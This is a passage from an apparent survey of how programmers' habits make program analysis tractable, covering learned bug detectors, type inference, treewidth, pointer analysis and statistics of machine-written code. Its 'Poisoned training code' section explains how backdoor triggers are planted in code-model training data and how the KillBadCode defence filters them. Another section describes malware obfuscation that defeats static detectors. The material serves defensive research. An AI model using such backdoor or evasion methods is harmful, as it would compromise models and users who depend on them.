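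Testing on inserted bugs had mainly led the researchers to underestimate how many bugs the model would miss, and using balanced tests had led them to underestimate its false alarms. Real bugs are harder to spot than random edits, partly because programmers tend to catch the obvious ones before saving their work.

The remedy was to train in two stages. The model learned first from about 295,000 functions, half with inserted bugs, and then from 626 real bugs among almost 119,000 correct functions. The table gives results for wrong variables on 336 other real bugs among 61,539 correct functions. The last column is calculated from He and colleagues' figures.

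| Training | Precision | Recall | Correct functions flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inserted bugs, balanced | 3% | 35% | 5.4% |
| Real bugs only | No warnings | 0% | 0% |
| Both in a single stage | 6% | 24% | 2.2% |
| Two stages, inserted bugs in both | 36% | 6% | 0.06% |
| Two stages, real bugs in the second | 65% | 14% | 0.04% |

The two-stage method reduced false alarms by a factor of more than 100 but missed six bugs out of seven. It missed a much smaller share of wrong-operator bugs, finding 44% of them at a precision of 52%. The model needed real bugs in the second stage to reach the highest precision, but when it was trained on only those 626 bugs, without the first stage, it learned to classify all code as correct.

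The model that He and colleagues used had learned to predict ordinary code from a large corpus before it was trained on bugs. A different network without this preparation reached a similar precision after the same two training stages, but found only 1% of the wrong variables. This suggests that general knowledge of how people write code lets a model learn from a few hundred bugs, although the two networks also differed in design.

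He and colleagues then ran their detectors on recent versions of more than a thousand open-source projects and checked 100 warnings of each type by hand. For wrong variables, 50 were bugs, 10 were other code quality problems and 40 were false alarms. For swapped arguments, 17 were bugs and 80 were false alarms, mostly about project-specific functions that had not appeared in training. Hindle and colleagues found the same limit when they tried to predict one project's code from another's. For wrong operators, only 6 warnings were bugs, but 80 were violations of Python conventions, such as using `==` instead of `is` to compare a value with `None`. Such comparisons usually work, but the model had learned to report them because developers had fixed them in the past.

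### Unusual changes

Maintainers may also want to know which of many incoming changes deserve attention. In *Information-Theoretic Detection of Unusual Source Code Changes*, Torres, Baltes and colleagues (2025) studied this in 95 Java projects, using frequency counts rather than a language model. They computed the Shannon entropy of the relative frequencies of tokens in the code, the same quantity that Juxta uses to compare alternatives. They did the same for pairs of connected elements in the code's syntax tree. They treated a change as an anomaly if it shifted these entropies by an unusual amount.

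In one example from Torres and colleagues, a class reads and writes database records. Adding a `hardDelete` method next to the existing `softDelete` is unremarkable. Adding a public `presentItem` method that displays a record is more surprising, because it uses different words and does a job the rest of the class does not. Torres and colleagues report a precision of over 60% for detecting unusual changes. That figure measures how often the flagged changes are unusual, not how often they contain bugs, and `presentItem` may work correctly.

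Counting tokens also discards their order. Swapping two arguments changes neither the token counts nor the token entropy, so this method cannot detect the kind of bug that DeepBugs was built to find. It is better suited to showing maintainers where a project is changing direction.

### Rare code that is right and common code that is wrong

Ray and colleagues give an example of each kind of failure. In Facebook's software kit for Android, one line created a logger, an object that records what the program does. The line was correct, but it had an entropy of 9.89 bits, higher than that of the Lucene bug, because nothing like it had appeared in the project before. Every new feature has to start with lines that have no precedent in the project. Unusual names have a similar effect. DeepBugs flagged `cs[i].width + each` because programmers rarely use `each` as the name of a number, but in this code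 `each` was a number.

In Netty, code that checked whether `maxHeaderSize` was positive raised an error that reported the value of `maxChunkSize` instead. The programmer had copied the statement from elsewhere and forgotten to change the name. Because the model had already seen the copied statement, its entropy was only 2.70 bits, compared with 8.45 bits for the correct version. Ranking by entropy would therefore have made the fix look more suspicious than the bug. A model that takes the whole function into account could in principle notice that the condition just above tests a different variable, but copying hides mistakes from a language model much as it does from a rule miner. An attacker can exploit the same weakness by planting faulty code in the training data.

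Longer-lived bugs are also less surprising. Ray and colleagues found that lines whose bugs developers fixed within about nine months were clearly more surprising than lines with longer-lived bugs, and that fixing the shorter-lived bugs lowered the entropy by about 2.7 bits. The drop was 0.1 to 0.2 bits for bugs that lasted between nine months and two years, and there was not necessarily any drop for older bugs. The researchers suggest that surprising bugs may be easier to find and fix, or may cause failures that users notice sooner. Either way, the bugs left in a mature program will tend to be hard to find using entropy.

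## Structural habits that make hard analyses cheap

The bug finders in the last two sections learn which tokens, calls and checks usually occur together. Human-written programs are also regular in their size and shape, which makes some analyses that use no statistics fast on them, even though the same analyses are impractically slow on the worst programs.

### Types that stay small

ML is a family of programming languages that includes Standard ML and OCaml. ML programmers rarely have to declare what kind of data a function takes or returns, because the compiler works it out from the code, a process called type inference. The function `f0 x = (x, x)` returns a pair containing its argument twice. The compiler infers that `f0` turns a value of any type *t* into a pair of *t*s. Each call can use a different *t*, so `f0` works on both numbers and pairs of numbers.

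A short program can make this inference very expensive:

```
f0 x = (x, x)
f1 y = f0 (f0 y)
f2 y = f1 (f1 y)
f3 y = f2 (f2 y)
f4 y = f3 (f3 y)
f5 y = f4 (f4 y)
```

Calling `f1` doubles *y* twice and gives ((*y*, *y*), (*y*, *y*)), which holds four copies. Each later function applies the previous one twice, which squares the number of copies:

| Function | `f0` | `f1` | `f2` | `f3` | `f4` | `f5` |
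|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copies in the result | 2 | 4 | 16 | 256 | 65,536 | 4,294,967,296 |

The *k*th function returns 2^(2^*k*) copies. The result's type has an entry for every copy, so the type of `f5` written in full has over four billion entries. The compiler has to infer this type before the program runs. Mairson (1990), in *Deciding ML Typability is Complete for Deterministic Exponential Time*, tried a program equivalent to the one that ends at `f4`. Inference took more than two minutes and 60 megabytes on a workstation of the time, and he stopped the printout of the type after 173 pages.

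A compiler can save space by storing each repeated part of a type once. Each doubling then adds only one pair, so the type of `f5` needs only 32 pairs. But the number of doublings doubles with each new line, so the type of `f30` would still need more than a billion.

For years many researchers believed that ML type inference was efficient on all programs. In a message headed *complexity of ML typing*, John Mitchell apologised for calling it linear in a 1988 paper with Bob Harper and added, "We now know that it is not even polynomial." Mairson proved that deciding whether an ML program has a type is complete for exponential time, which means it is as hard as any problem an algorithm can solve in exponential time. Kfoury, Tiuryn and Urzyczyn proved the same result at about the same time by a different method.

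Mairson's proof uses the doubling in the example. The function `f10` applies `f0` 1,024 times. Mairson replaced `f0` with a function whose type encodes one step of a Turing machine, a simple mathematical model of a computer. To type-check a short program, the compiler must then simulate exponentially many steps of the machine, and the program has a type exactly when the machine accepts its input.

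Most ML compilers nevertheless infer types quickly. Pottier and Rémy, in *The Essence of ML Type Inference*, give two reasons. The types in real programs usually stay small, and programmers do not nest definitions deeply inside other definitions. McAllester (2003), in *A Logical Algorithm for ML Type Inference*, put the first condition as limits on how many arguments functions take and on how far functions take other functions as arguments. Under those limits his algorithm runs in time proportional to

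*n* α(*n*) + *d n*

Here *n* is the length of the program, and α(*n*) grows so slowly that it stays below 5 for any program that could exist. The depth *d* measures the nesting of definitions, and McAllester argues that it will not exceed 5 in practical programs, even those with hundreds of layers of modules. Doubling the length of a program therefore roughly doubles the time.

The example program defines each function after the previous one, not inside it, so its nesting is shallow. Type inference on it is slow only because its types grow. Its text is so repetitive that a language model could predict most of the rest from the first three lines. The program is a practical example of the problem raised at the start, that predictable text can still be very hard to analyse. The regularity that helps type inference is the small size of types, and cross-entropy does not measure type size.

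ML's design helps keep types small, because a programmer can define a complicated data structure once and then refer to it by a short name such as `list`. Pottier and Rémy report that compilers have more trouble with programs that have larger types, for instance in the part of OCaml that writes out object types in full. On ordinary programs, even implementations with known inefficiencies perform well.

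### Control flow that is almost a tree

A control-flow graph shows the order in which a program can execute its statements. Each statement is a node, and a line connects it to every statement that may come next. This fragment has five nodes:

```
while (more)       A
    if (urgent)    B
        send();    C
    else
        store();   D
close();           E
```

The lines are A–B, A–E, B–C, B–D, C–A and D–A, where the last two return to the top of the loop.

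Treewidth measures how close a graph is to a tree. To find it, one puts the nodes into groups called bags and arranges the bags in a tree, following two rules. The two ends of every line must appear together in some bag, and the bags containing any given node must be connected to each other in the tree. The width of an arrangement is the size of its largest bag minus one, and the treewidth is the smallest width of any arrangement. For the fragment above, the bags {A, B, C}, {A, B, D} and {A, E} in a row satisfy both rules, so the treewidth is 2. A tree has treewidth 1.

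Small bags let an algorithm solve a problem piece by piece. Removing A and B from the graph separates C from D, so once a compiler has chosen options for A and B, it can find the best option for C without considering D. Suppose it must choose one of four options for each of 100 statements, and each choice affects only neighbouring statements. There are 4^100, or about 10^60, combinations. With bags of at most seven statements, the compiler needs to consider only 4^7 = 16,384 combinations per bag, or about 1.6 million for 100 bags. With bags of three, it considers about 6,400.

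In 1998 Mikkel Thorup showed that the control-flow graph of any C program without `goto`, the statement that jumps to an arbitrary place, has treewidth at most 6. Gustedt, Mæhle and Telle explain how the bound arises in *The Treewidth of Java Programs*. Programs built only from loops and if-statements have treewidth at most 2. Four other features each add at most 1, however often the programmer uses them: `break`, `continue`, `return`, and conditions that the program stops evaluating once the answer is clear. For example, every plain `continue` in a loop jumps to the same statement, so adding that statement to each of the loop's bags covers all these jumps. Bags that belong to an inner loop need only the inner loop's target.

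The bound needed a small correction because the treewidth can be 7 in some variants of C, according to *Series-Parallel-Loop Decompositions of Control-flow Graphs* (Cai, Goharshady and colleagues, 2026). With unrestricted `goto`, the treewidth has no bound. Java has no `goto`, but programmers can label loops and jump out of any labelled loop from deep inside it. Gustedt and colleagues constructed Java methods with *k* labels and a treewidth of at least 2*k* + 1.

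Real programs are well below these limits. Gustedt and colleagues computed upper bounds on the treewidth of 9,387 methods in Java's standard library and found an average of 2.7. Nearly all had a treewidth of 2 or 3, and only one reached 5. The average for 3,135 methods from application programs was 2.58. Labelled jumps, which could remove the limit, appeared in about 0.1% of the library's methods. *Algorithms for Algebraic Path Properties in Concurrent Systems of Constant Treewidth Components* (2015) reports that programs in several languages typically have low treewidth, even though `goto` removes the guarantee.

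The bound comes from the grammar of the language, so it holds for every C program without `goto`, whoever or whatever wrote it. Programmers' habits explain why the average is under 3 when the limit is 6 or 7, and why few people use labelled jumps in Java. The grammar also partly reflects the needs of human readers, because the original objection to `goto` was that it made programs hard to understand.

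Compilers benefit most clearly in register allocation. A processor has a few very fast storage places called registers, and two variables that are in use at the same time cannot share one. If any pattern of such conflicts is allowed, no fast algorithm can guarantee a result within any constant factor of the smallest number of registers needed, unless P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt. For C without `goto`, Thorup's method comes within a factor of 4 of that number, in time proportional to the program's length.

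Low treewidth also speeds up other analyses. Cai and colleagues list model checking, which tests whether every run of a system satisfies a logical formula, and whole-program searches for null pointers, where the time to answer individual queries falls from quadratic to linear. *On the Tree Width of Ada Programs* adds estimates of a program's longest possible running time. *Optimal Dyck Reachability for Data-Dependence and Alias Analysis* (2019) uses low treewidth to track which values depend on which others.

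Many graphs of low treewidth cannot come from a program. Six nodes that are all connected to one another have a treewidth of only 5, but they need 15 edges, and six statements with at most two successors each have at most 12. Cai and colleagues therefore replaced treewidth with a description that covers exactly the graphs of structured programs. It builds each graph by combining smaller ones in sequence, in alternative branches, or in a loop, as the program's text does. For real programs, their algorithm can determine exactly whether all variables fit into a given number of registers, up to 20, while earlier exact methods managed only 8. Common x86 processors have 16, so the more precise description made an exact answer practical for them.

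### How C programmers use pointers

A pointer analysis works out, for each place where a program follows a pointer, a set of memory locations that the pointer might refer to. A set that is too large is still correct, but it makes later analyses vague. Consider four assignments, where `&s1` means the address of `s1`:

```
p = &s1;
p = &s2;
q = &s3;
q = p;
```

Andersen's 1994 algorithm copies the possible targets of `p` to `q`. It finds that `p` may point to `s1` or `s2`, and `q` to any of the three. In the worst case, its running time grows with the cube of the program's length. Steensgaard's 1996 algorithm takes almost linear time because it treats an assignment as if it worked in both directions. It merges the targets of `p` and `q`, so it wrongly includes `s3` among the possible targets of `p`.

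Das (2000), in *Unification-based Pointer Analysis with Directional Assignments*, looked for a compromise by reading a lot of C code. He found that programmers mostly use pointers to pass a function the address of a data structure or of a value to be updated. An analysis of this use mainly needs to know what the function's own pointer refers to. Distinguishing the pointers stored inside those objects matters much less. His algorithm therefore respects the direction of assignments only at the top level. In the example, it gives the same sets for `p` and `q` as Andersen's, but it merges the contents of `s1`, `s2` and `s3`. If `s1` holds a pointer to *u* and `s2` a pointer to *v*, it assumes that each could point to *u* or *v*.

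Das compared the average number of possible targets at each place where a program follows a pointer:

| Program | Lines | Steensgaard | Das | Andersen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| perl | 26,871 | 36.1 | 22.2 | 22.2 |
| vortex (a database) | 67,211 | 1,064.5 | 59.3 | 45.5 |
| gcc (a compiler) | 205,406 | 245.8 | 7.7 | 7.7 |
| Microsoft Word 97 | 2,150,793 | 27,258.6 | 11,219.5 | could not run |

The compromise lost almost no precision except on vortex, which departs from the habit by often using pointers to other pointers and also changing the inner pointers directly. On Word 97 the algorithm took about two minutes, twice as long as Steensgaard's.

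Das's algorithm is correct for any C program, even one that breaks the habit. Only its precision depends on how people write C. This directly supports the earlier suggestion that programmers' habits affect how many false alarms a sound tool raises. However, the Word 97 average is far too large to be useful, and the algorithm lists roughly 16,000 possible targets at about 70% of the places where Word follows a pointer. It works well at many of the remaining places, including over 40% of those where Word changes memory through a pointer.

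### Other reasons why program analysis works

These analyses also succeed because they answer easier questions than those that are undecidable by Rice's theorem. An ML compiler rejects `if true then 1 else "one"` because the two branches have different types, although the program would always return 1. An analysis of a control-flow graph usually assumes that the program could take any branch. Das's algorithm ignores the order of statements and does not distinguish between calls to the same function.

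Such approximations make the questions decidable for all programs. Regularity cannot do this, because loops and if-statements are enough to simulate any Turing machine, so the halting problem is undecidable even for programs whose control-flow graphs have treewidth 2. Regularity does affect how long the approximate analysis takes and how much precision it loses. For ML this effect is enormous, since the same compiler handles long ordinary programs quickly and fails on six short lines. In Das's comparison, programmers' habits explain why a fast approximation is nearly as precise as a slow one, but not why either is precise enough to be useful.

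Most tool builders also limit themselves to checking simple properties, such as whether a pointer can be null or a lock remains held, and few try to establish that a program does what its users want. Tool builders also accept some mistakes. Coverity's developers, for example, let it miss some bugs to avoid false alarms.

Analysing a program in parts also saves effort. Steensgaard wrote that most compilers and programming tools of his time examined one procedure at a time, because the usual methods needed too much computation on whole large programs. Working in parts succeeds only if the parts are small and the connections between them simple, which depends on how programmers divide up their code. Some of the gains also came from better algorithms. *Ultra-fast Aliasing Analysis using CLA* (2001) presented a faster way to compute Andersen's analysis itself, a year after Das had offered a substitute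 that needed less computation.

Programmers also adapt their code to the tools. Astrée, an analyser that Cousot and his colleagues developed for safety-critical control software such as aircraft software, was designed for C programs without dynamic memory allocation or recursion. A team that wants Astrée to prove its software free of certain errors has to stay within such limits. Type checking has a similar effect on a much larger scale. When an ML compiler rejects a program or takes too long to check it, the programmer rewrites it, so published ML code has already passed through the compiler. The small types in that code may therefore be partly a result of type inference as well as a reason that inference is fast, and a survey of published code cannot separate the two.

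### Predicting the answer from surface signs

Hindle and colleagues took a "leap of faith" that easily detected signs in code usually reveal what a computationally demanding analysis would find. They based this on the idea that programmers tend to be repetitive and "not too creative". Low treewidth and small types are also easy to detect, but they indicate how much computation an analysis will need rather than what it will find.

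They proposed to combine the signs with Bayes' rule:

*p*(fact | signs) = *p*(signs | fact) × *p*(fact) / *p*(signs)

Take the fact to be that a piece of code which builds text can overflow its storage. With invented numbers, suppose this is true of 2% of such places, and that 60% of the faulty places use `strcat` but only 5% of the safe ones do. A place that uses `strcat` is then faulty with probability

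(0.6 × 0.02) / (0.6 × 0.02 + 0.05 × 0.98) ≈ 20%.

Suppose also that 90% of the faulty places lack a length check nearby, compared with 30% of the safe ones. If the two signs are independent, finding both raises the probability of a fault to about 42%. The tool can look for both signs without working out what the code does, but code that shows both is still more likely to be safe than faulty.

An earlier tool, Merlin, used probabilistic rules of this kind, but its designers had chosen them by intuition. Hindle and colleagues wanted to estimate the probabilities from large bodies of code, which requires many examples whose right answers are known. They suggested using libraries whose correct order of calls is known, records of past bug fixes, and volunteers or paid workers who would label code by hand.

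## Obfuscated code and code written by language models

If program analysis works because people write code for other people to read, it should work less well when the author has other aims. People who write malicious software want to stop others from understanding it. Language models, which write a growing share of new code, are trained on human-written programs, but they have no need to save effort and no colleagues who must maintain the code.

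### Code written to resist analysis

Early malware scanners searched programs for known patterns, and malware authors could evade them with simple changes to the code. Researchers then built detectors that use static analysis to work out what a program does, and these did well against the malware of the time. In 2007, Moser, Kruegel and Kirda tested whether a malware author who knows how such detectors work could evade them. They built a tool that disguises programs so that static analysis cannot determine which values a program uses or in what order its instructions run. Advanced detectors missed the disguised programs, and the researchers proved that the basic disguise is hard for any static analyser to defeat. They concluded that static analysis alone might no longer be enough to identify malware.

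Programs that are hard to analyze are therefore easy to produce deliberately. They are rare in ordinary software because programmers gain nothing from writing them. This supports the claim that analysis depends on how people write code, but it doesn't show which habit matters, because the obfuscation changed both the text and the structure of the programs.

### Recovering lost names

Minification is a milder form of obfuscation. Websites often send visitors minified JavaScript, in which a tool has shortened variable names and removed spaces, either to speed up downloads or to make the code hard to understand. The program's structure stays the same, as do the names of library functions and of fields such as `length`.

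Raychev, Vechev and Krause (2015), in *Predicting Program Properties from "Big Code"*, used what remains to guess the lost names. Their tool, JSNice, learns from a large body of code how well pairs of names fit together in a given relationship, and then picks the names with the highest total score. One of their examples contains this loop:

```
var r = e.length;
for (; i < r; i += t) { ... }
```

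JSNice keeps the name `i` and renames `t` to `step`. For `r` it has two good candidates:

| Name for `r` | Score for `i += t` | Score for `i < r` | Score for `r = e.length` | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `len` | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 1.7 |
| `length` | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 1.6 |

Judged only by the line that defines it, `r` should be called `length`. JSNice chooses `len` because programmers more often compare `i` with `len`.

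The researchers trained JSNice on 324,501 files from GitHub and tested it on 2,710 files from 50 projects on another site, which they had minified themselves. It restored 63.4% of the names exactly. The test is strict, since `len` counts as wrong if the programmer wrote `length`. Leaving the minified code alone would have scored 25.3%, because minification does not change every name. If JSNice kept all the unchanged names, it recovered about half of the others. Training on only 1% of the files reduced accuracy to 41.2%.

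JSNice can also predict the types of a function's parameters. On 396 test programs whose authors had declared such types, it made a prediction for 66.9% of the parameters, and 81.6% of its predictions matched the declarations. Always guessing "string", the most common type, would have been right 37.8% of the time. Of the 396 programs, 107 passed a type checker with the programmers' own declarations, and 227 passed with JSNice's predictions.

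Unlike a name, a type describes part of a program's behavior, so these results support Hindle and colleagues' "leap of faith" better than their own experiment on predicting the next token does. The predictions are still guesses, and Raychev and colleagues recommend checking them with a tool that can prove them right or wrong.

Minified code keeps the structure of human-written code, which is why corpus statistics work on it. An analyser that tracks values doesn't need the names, but the malware results suggest that it depends on programmers not having deliberately hidden those values.

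### Poisoned training code

Some attackers write code to mislead a language model rather than an analyser. They add altered samples to the model's training data. Each sample contains a trigger, such as an odd fragment in a variable name or a statement that has no effect, and the response the attacker wants. Training on this data gives the model a backdoor.

Sun, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Show Me Your Code! Kill Code Poisoning*, found that triggers make code less predictable. Their tool, KillBadCode, uses this to clean a set of training data before anyone trains a model on it:

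1. It trains a four-token n-gram model on about 2,000 samples of clean code.
2. It measures the cross-entropy of each suspect sample, then deletes one token at a time and measures again.
3. Whenever a deletion lowers the cross-entropy, it records the size of the drop against that token.
4. It adds up the drops for each token over all samples, treats the ten tokens with the highest totals as triggers, and discards every sample that contains one of them.

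The totals are needed because many harmless tokens look odd in individual samples. Suppose, with invented numbers, that deleting `hex` lowers the cross-entropy of five samples by 0.5 bits each, while deleting the trigger `rb` lowers that of 100 samples by 0.1 bits each. `hex` looks more suspicious in any one sample, but its total is only 2.5 bits, compared with 10 for `rb`.

Sun and colleagues tested KillBadCode against five ways of poisoning data on four tasks, such as finding defects and searching for code, with 1% of the training samples poisoned each time. It found every poisoned sample in all 20 tests, but it also discarded some clean ones. The reported average is 8.3% of clean samples, although the 20 separate figures average about 7% and range from 0.5% to 23.4%.

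The paper also reports precision mostly above 85%, which is possible only if the test had roughly as many poisoned samples as clean ones. If 1% of samples were poisoned and the method discarded 7% of the clean ones, only about one in eight discarded samples would be poisoned. The same base-rate effect produces so many false alarms in bug finding, but it does less harm here because nobody has to read the discarded samples. On the defect-finding task, cleaning the data cut the attack's success rate from 99% to 34%, close to the 31% that a model trained only on clean data produces through ordinary mistakes. Accuracy on normal inputs hardly changed.

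Larger models were worse detectors. On one poisoned dataset, the n-gram model wrongly flagged 4% of clean samples. CodeBERT, a neural model of code, flagged 65% and missed many poisoned samples, and the much larger CodeLlama flagged 93%. The researchers attribute this to neural models using so much context that one odd token barely changes their predictions. They support this with the token `rb`, which stood out by a factor of more than 12 under the n-gram model but looked ordinary under CodeBERT.

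How well KillBadCode works depends heavily on how it splits code into tokens. With CodeBERT's method, which produces larger pieces, KillBadCode found 8% of the poisoned samples in the defect-finding task, down from 100%. It also ignores triggers in comments and cannot tell whether an already trained model has a backdoor.

An attacker who knows about the method can choose less conspicuous triggers, but KillBadCode still found about 95% and 96% of the poisoned samples on average in two such attacks. A very common token such as `get` would look natural as a trigger, but it appears in 61% of the Python samples in one dataset, so a model would not easily learn to link it to the attacker's response. In the researchers' test, it worked much less well than `rb`. Triggers of this kind need to be rare to work, which makes them easier to detect.

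### The regularity of machine-written code

*What is the Difference Between Me and You?* (Improta, Liguori and Cotroneo, 2026) is the largest comparison of human and machine code covered here. It pairs each of 787,562 Python, Java and C functions from about 34,000 GitHub projects with functions that language models wrote from the same short description. The models were DeepSeek-Coder, Qwen2.5-Coder and one from OpenAI, which was GPT-3.5 for Python and Java and gpt-oss-20B for C. All were well behind the best models by the time the study appeared.

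For each author, human or machine, the researchers trained n-gram models on 90% of the code and measured cross-entropy on the rest. When the code was left as written, DeepSeek's was the most predictable in every language, at 3.4 to 4.3 bits per token, compared with 4.3 to 5.1 for human code. But GPT-3.5's Python was less predictable than human Python (5.26 bits against 5.06), and Qwen's C was about as predictable as human C.

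They then replaced every name and literal value with a label for its role, so that `total = price * 2` would become something like "variable = variable * number". Cross-entropy fell below 1 bit per token, which shows that much of the unpredictability of code comes from names. Human code was now the least predictable in all three languages. In Python it took about 0.95 bits per token, against 0.82 for GPT-3.5 and Qwen and 0.75 for DeepSeek. GPT-3.5's Python had looked less predictable only because its names were more varied. The remaining difference is consistent but small, with a model giving the right next token a probability about 9% to 15% higher in machine-written code.

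The researchers also trained models on one author's code and tested them on the code of others. The table shows the perplexities. The first column of figures follows from the cross-entropies for human code as written.

| Language | Trained on human code, tested on human code | Trained on machine code, tested on human code |
|---|---|---|
| Python | 33 | 88–89 |
| Java | 20 | 45–55 |
| C | 24 | 96–143 |

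Models trained on machine-written code predict human code badly, while the predictions of models trained on human code worsen much less on machine-written code. One explanation is that machine-written code mostly uses a subset of the forms common in human code. The amount of training data may also contribute, because the machine-written functions were on average about half as long and so provided fewer training tokens.

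These results weaken the idea that code is regular only because its author finds it hard to write and wants others to understand it. A language model has learned to predict what programmers usually write, so it tends to write code in the usual forms, even if programmers' reasons for using them don't apply to it.

The models' code may be more regular partly because it does less. Improta and colleagues think the human functions are longer because they handle errors, unusual inputs and configuration that the models leave out. They did not test whether any of the functions work, so the study can't show whether the models do the same job in a more regular way or leave part of it undone.

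Newer models may also behave differently. The researchers gave 600 tasks to Claude Opus 4.8, released in May 2026, and its functions were 79% to 99% as long as the human-written ones, depending on the language. They did not report its cross-entropy.

The shorter functions also have fewer branches and shallower nesting than human ones. Analyses that are fast on human code because of its simple structure should therefore be fast on this code too. It is harder to tell whether their warnings would be equally useful.

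### Different authors, different warnings

Improta and colleagues ran a widely used checker for each language on all the functions and sorted the warnings by the kind of correction needed. Neither humans nor models were consistently better. In Python, human code produced about 429,000 warnings, GPT-3.5's code 185,000 and Qwen's code 575,000. In Java, Qwen's code produced the fewest.

The kinds of warning differed more clearly. Nearly half of the warnings on human Python came from a single rule against using parts of an object that its author marked as internal. Programmers often break this rule on purpose. Almost half of the warnings on human Java concerned the logic of a function, most often that it had too many branches. Machines more often produced boilerplate that served no purpose, such as parameters that the function never uses:

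| Warnings about unused parameters | Human | OpenAI | DeepSeek | Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Python | 27,000 | 33,000 | 112,000 | 213,000 |
| C | 17,000 | 23,000 | 88,000 | 53,000 |

The task may explain part of this difference. The researchers gave DeepSeek and Qwen the parameter list of the human-written function, so a function that did less than the original would leave some parameters unused.

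Security warnings differed by language. GPT-3.5's Python had about 13,400 warnings that an attacker might be able to run commands, six times as many as the human Python. In C, human code had the most high-severity warnings, about 13,600 compared with 5,900 to 11,500 for the models, largely because it had more buffer overflows. However, the checker cannot find problems in missing or malformed functions, which made up 16% of Qwen's C functions and 4% of the human ones.

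The link between predictability and warnings also depended on the author. Among human functions of similar length, the less predictable ones had slightly more warnings, with correlations of 0.05 to 0.06. This is in the same direction as Ray and colleagues' result for real bugs, but even weaker. In Python, the sign reversed for DeepSeek (−0.18) and Qwen (−0.14), so their more predictable functions had more warnings. The researchers measured predictability with a model trained on the same author's code, so useless code that a language model often wrote counted as predictable. Someone using such a model to read DeepSeek's Python from most to least surprising would tend to reach these warnings late.

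### Do checkers stay accurate on machine code?

The study does not show whether a warning is as likely to be right on machine code as on human code. The researchers saw no systematic errors in a random selection of warnings, but they did not estimate each tool's precision. They argue that a rule's false-positive rate is the same for every author, so it cancels out when they compare authors. This assumes what they need to show, and they accept that it fails where a rule interacts with an author's style. For example, many of the warnings that the rule about internal parts of objects gives on human code concern deliberate choices.

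Precision can change even if the checker treats both kinds of code alike. Suppose it catches half of all faulty lines and wrongly flags 0.5% of correct ones:

| Faulty lines per 1,000 | Share of warnings that are right |
|---|---|
| 5 | 33% |
| 10 | 50% |
| 20 | 67% |

Warnings about a certain mistake are therefore more trustworthy when the machine writing the code makes that mistake more often. The larger risk may be the mistakes a checker misses. A detector that He and colleagues trained on artificial bugs missed many more when tested on real ones. Moving from human to machine mistakes is a different change, but it could have a similar effect on a detector trained only on human bugs.

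### When one model's habit becomes the norm

Tools that learn rules by counting assume most code is right. A programming assistant that makes the same mistake throughout a project can break this assumption much faster than individual programmers could. Suppose 190 of 200 calls to a function check whether it failed. By the formula of Engler and colleagues, the rule that callers must check scores 2.4, and its ten violations are worth reading. If an assistant then adds 100 calls without checking for failure, the rule holds in only 190 of 300 cases, its score falls to −15.4, and all 110 violations move to the bottom of the list, including the ten the tool would have ranked highly before.

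Missing checks are a realistic example. In C, DeepSeek's code drew about 17,000 warnings for ignoring a result that could report a failure. Each of the other authors, including the humans, drew fewer than 7,600 warnings for faulty checks of all kinds combined.

Some methods do not depend on what the majority of the code does. The warnings in the study come from rules that people wrote, so they appear however common the mistake is. Contradictions between MUST beliefs can also still be detected when a mistake is repeated. A tool can also learn from code that the assistant did not write. KillBadCode similarly learns from a separate set of clean samples, and in one test it still found every poisoned sample when half of the data was poisoned. Its deletion test would not find missing checks, though, because there is no token to delete.

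A uniform habit also makes mistakes easier to find. Once somebody has recognised the mistake, a single rule can find every copy, whereas mistakes that people make in different ways may need many rules.

Comparing code from several models gives less protection than it might seem to. In all three languages, code from different models was statistically closer to other machine code than to human code. In Python and Java, a model trained on GPT-3.5's code predicted DeepSeek's code better than it predicted other code from GPT-3.5. Improta and colleagues tested Claude Opus 4.8 on tasks chosen from those where code from at least two earlier models had triggered the same kind of warning. Claude's code also triggered that kind of warning on 63% of them. The warning categories are broad and the tasks were hard for humans too, so the 63% probably overstates how much the models have in common. But models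 that learned from much of the same code are no more independent than the related file systems that Juxta compared.

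## Statistical regularity in trained weights

Programmers repeat themselves to save effort and to be understood, and language models repeat the forms they learned from programmers. Neither reason applies to the weights of a neural network, which are set by training and which nobody has to read. Hindle and colleagues asked how well some parts of Java code predict the rest, and one can still ask the same about weights.

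### How many bits a weight needs

The most direct evidence comes from researchers who compress model files. Lossless compression, which lets the user recover every number exactly, saves space only where the data are predictable. Developers usually store the weights of large language models in a 16-bit format called BF16, with one bit for the sign, eight for an exponent and seven for a fraction:

weight = ± 2^(exponent − 127) × (1 + fraction)

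The weight 0.15625 is 2^−3 × 1.25, so its stored exponent is 124 and its fraction is 0.25. The exponent gives a weight's rough size. All positive weights from 0.125 up to 0.25 have this exponent, and the fraction locates each one within that range.

Zhang, Sui and colleagues (2025), in *70% Size, 100% Accuracy*, measured the entropy of the sign, exponent and fraction of BF16 weights in recent language models. The sign and fraction used nearly all their bits, but the exponent carried only about 2.6 bits of information in its eight. Later measurements of the exponent agree fairly well. *ZipServ* (2026) reports 2.57 to 2.74 bits for models from the Llama, Mistral and Qwen families. Bravo, Horváth and colleagues (2026), in *NeuralZip*, found 2.69 to 3.35 bits for the exponent and 6.97 for the fraction. A BF16 weight therefore carries about 10.5 to 11.5 bits of information in its 16, and compression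 shrinks the file by about 30%.

The exponents are also similar across networks. *ZipNN* (Hershcovitch, Wood and colleagues, 2024) found that only about 40 of the 256 possible exponents occurred in the language models it examined, and that 12 of them covered almost 99.9% of the weights. An image model gave similar results. Bravo and colleagues compressed one network with tables built from another. Tables from Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 7B compressed Microsoft's Phi-4 to a file only 1.4% larger than Phi-4's own tables did. By contrast, code from one Java project was a poor predictor of code in another.

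This regularity means very little, because random numbers have it too. Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *LCT*, calculated that random numbers from a standard normal distribution, rounded to BF16, have an exponent entropy of 2.545 bits and a total entropy of 10.464 bits. The exponent entropy in the six largest groups of weights in the language model Nemotron-H-8B was 2.58 to 2.70 bits, so by this measure the trained weights are slightly less predictable than the random numbers.

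The exponents have low entropy because each one covers a range of sizes twice as wide as the range below it. About 30% of normally distributed numbers lie between half a standard deviation and one standard deviation from zero, 27% between one and two, and 19% between a quarter and a half. If the standard deviation is a power of two, each of these ranges has a single exponent, so three exponents cover about three quarters of the numbers and seven cover about 97%. *ZipServ* reports that the seven most common exponents cover 96.4% of the weights in Llama-3 and 97.4% in a Mistral model. The low entropy shows that weights have similar sizes, which is also true of random starting weights.

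### Why context helps so little

Code is predictable mainly because of context, so shuffling the tokens of a Java file would destroy most of its predictability. Hershcovitch and colleagues tested whether the same is true of weights by randomly shuffling a model's weights and compressing the exponents again. The compression ratio changed by no more than 0.05%.

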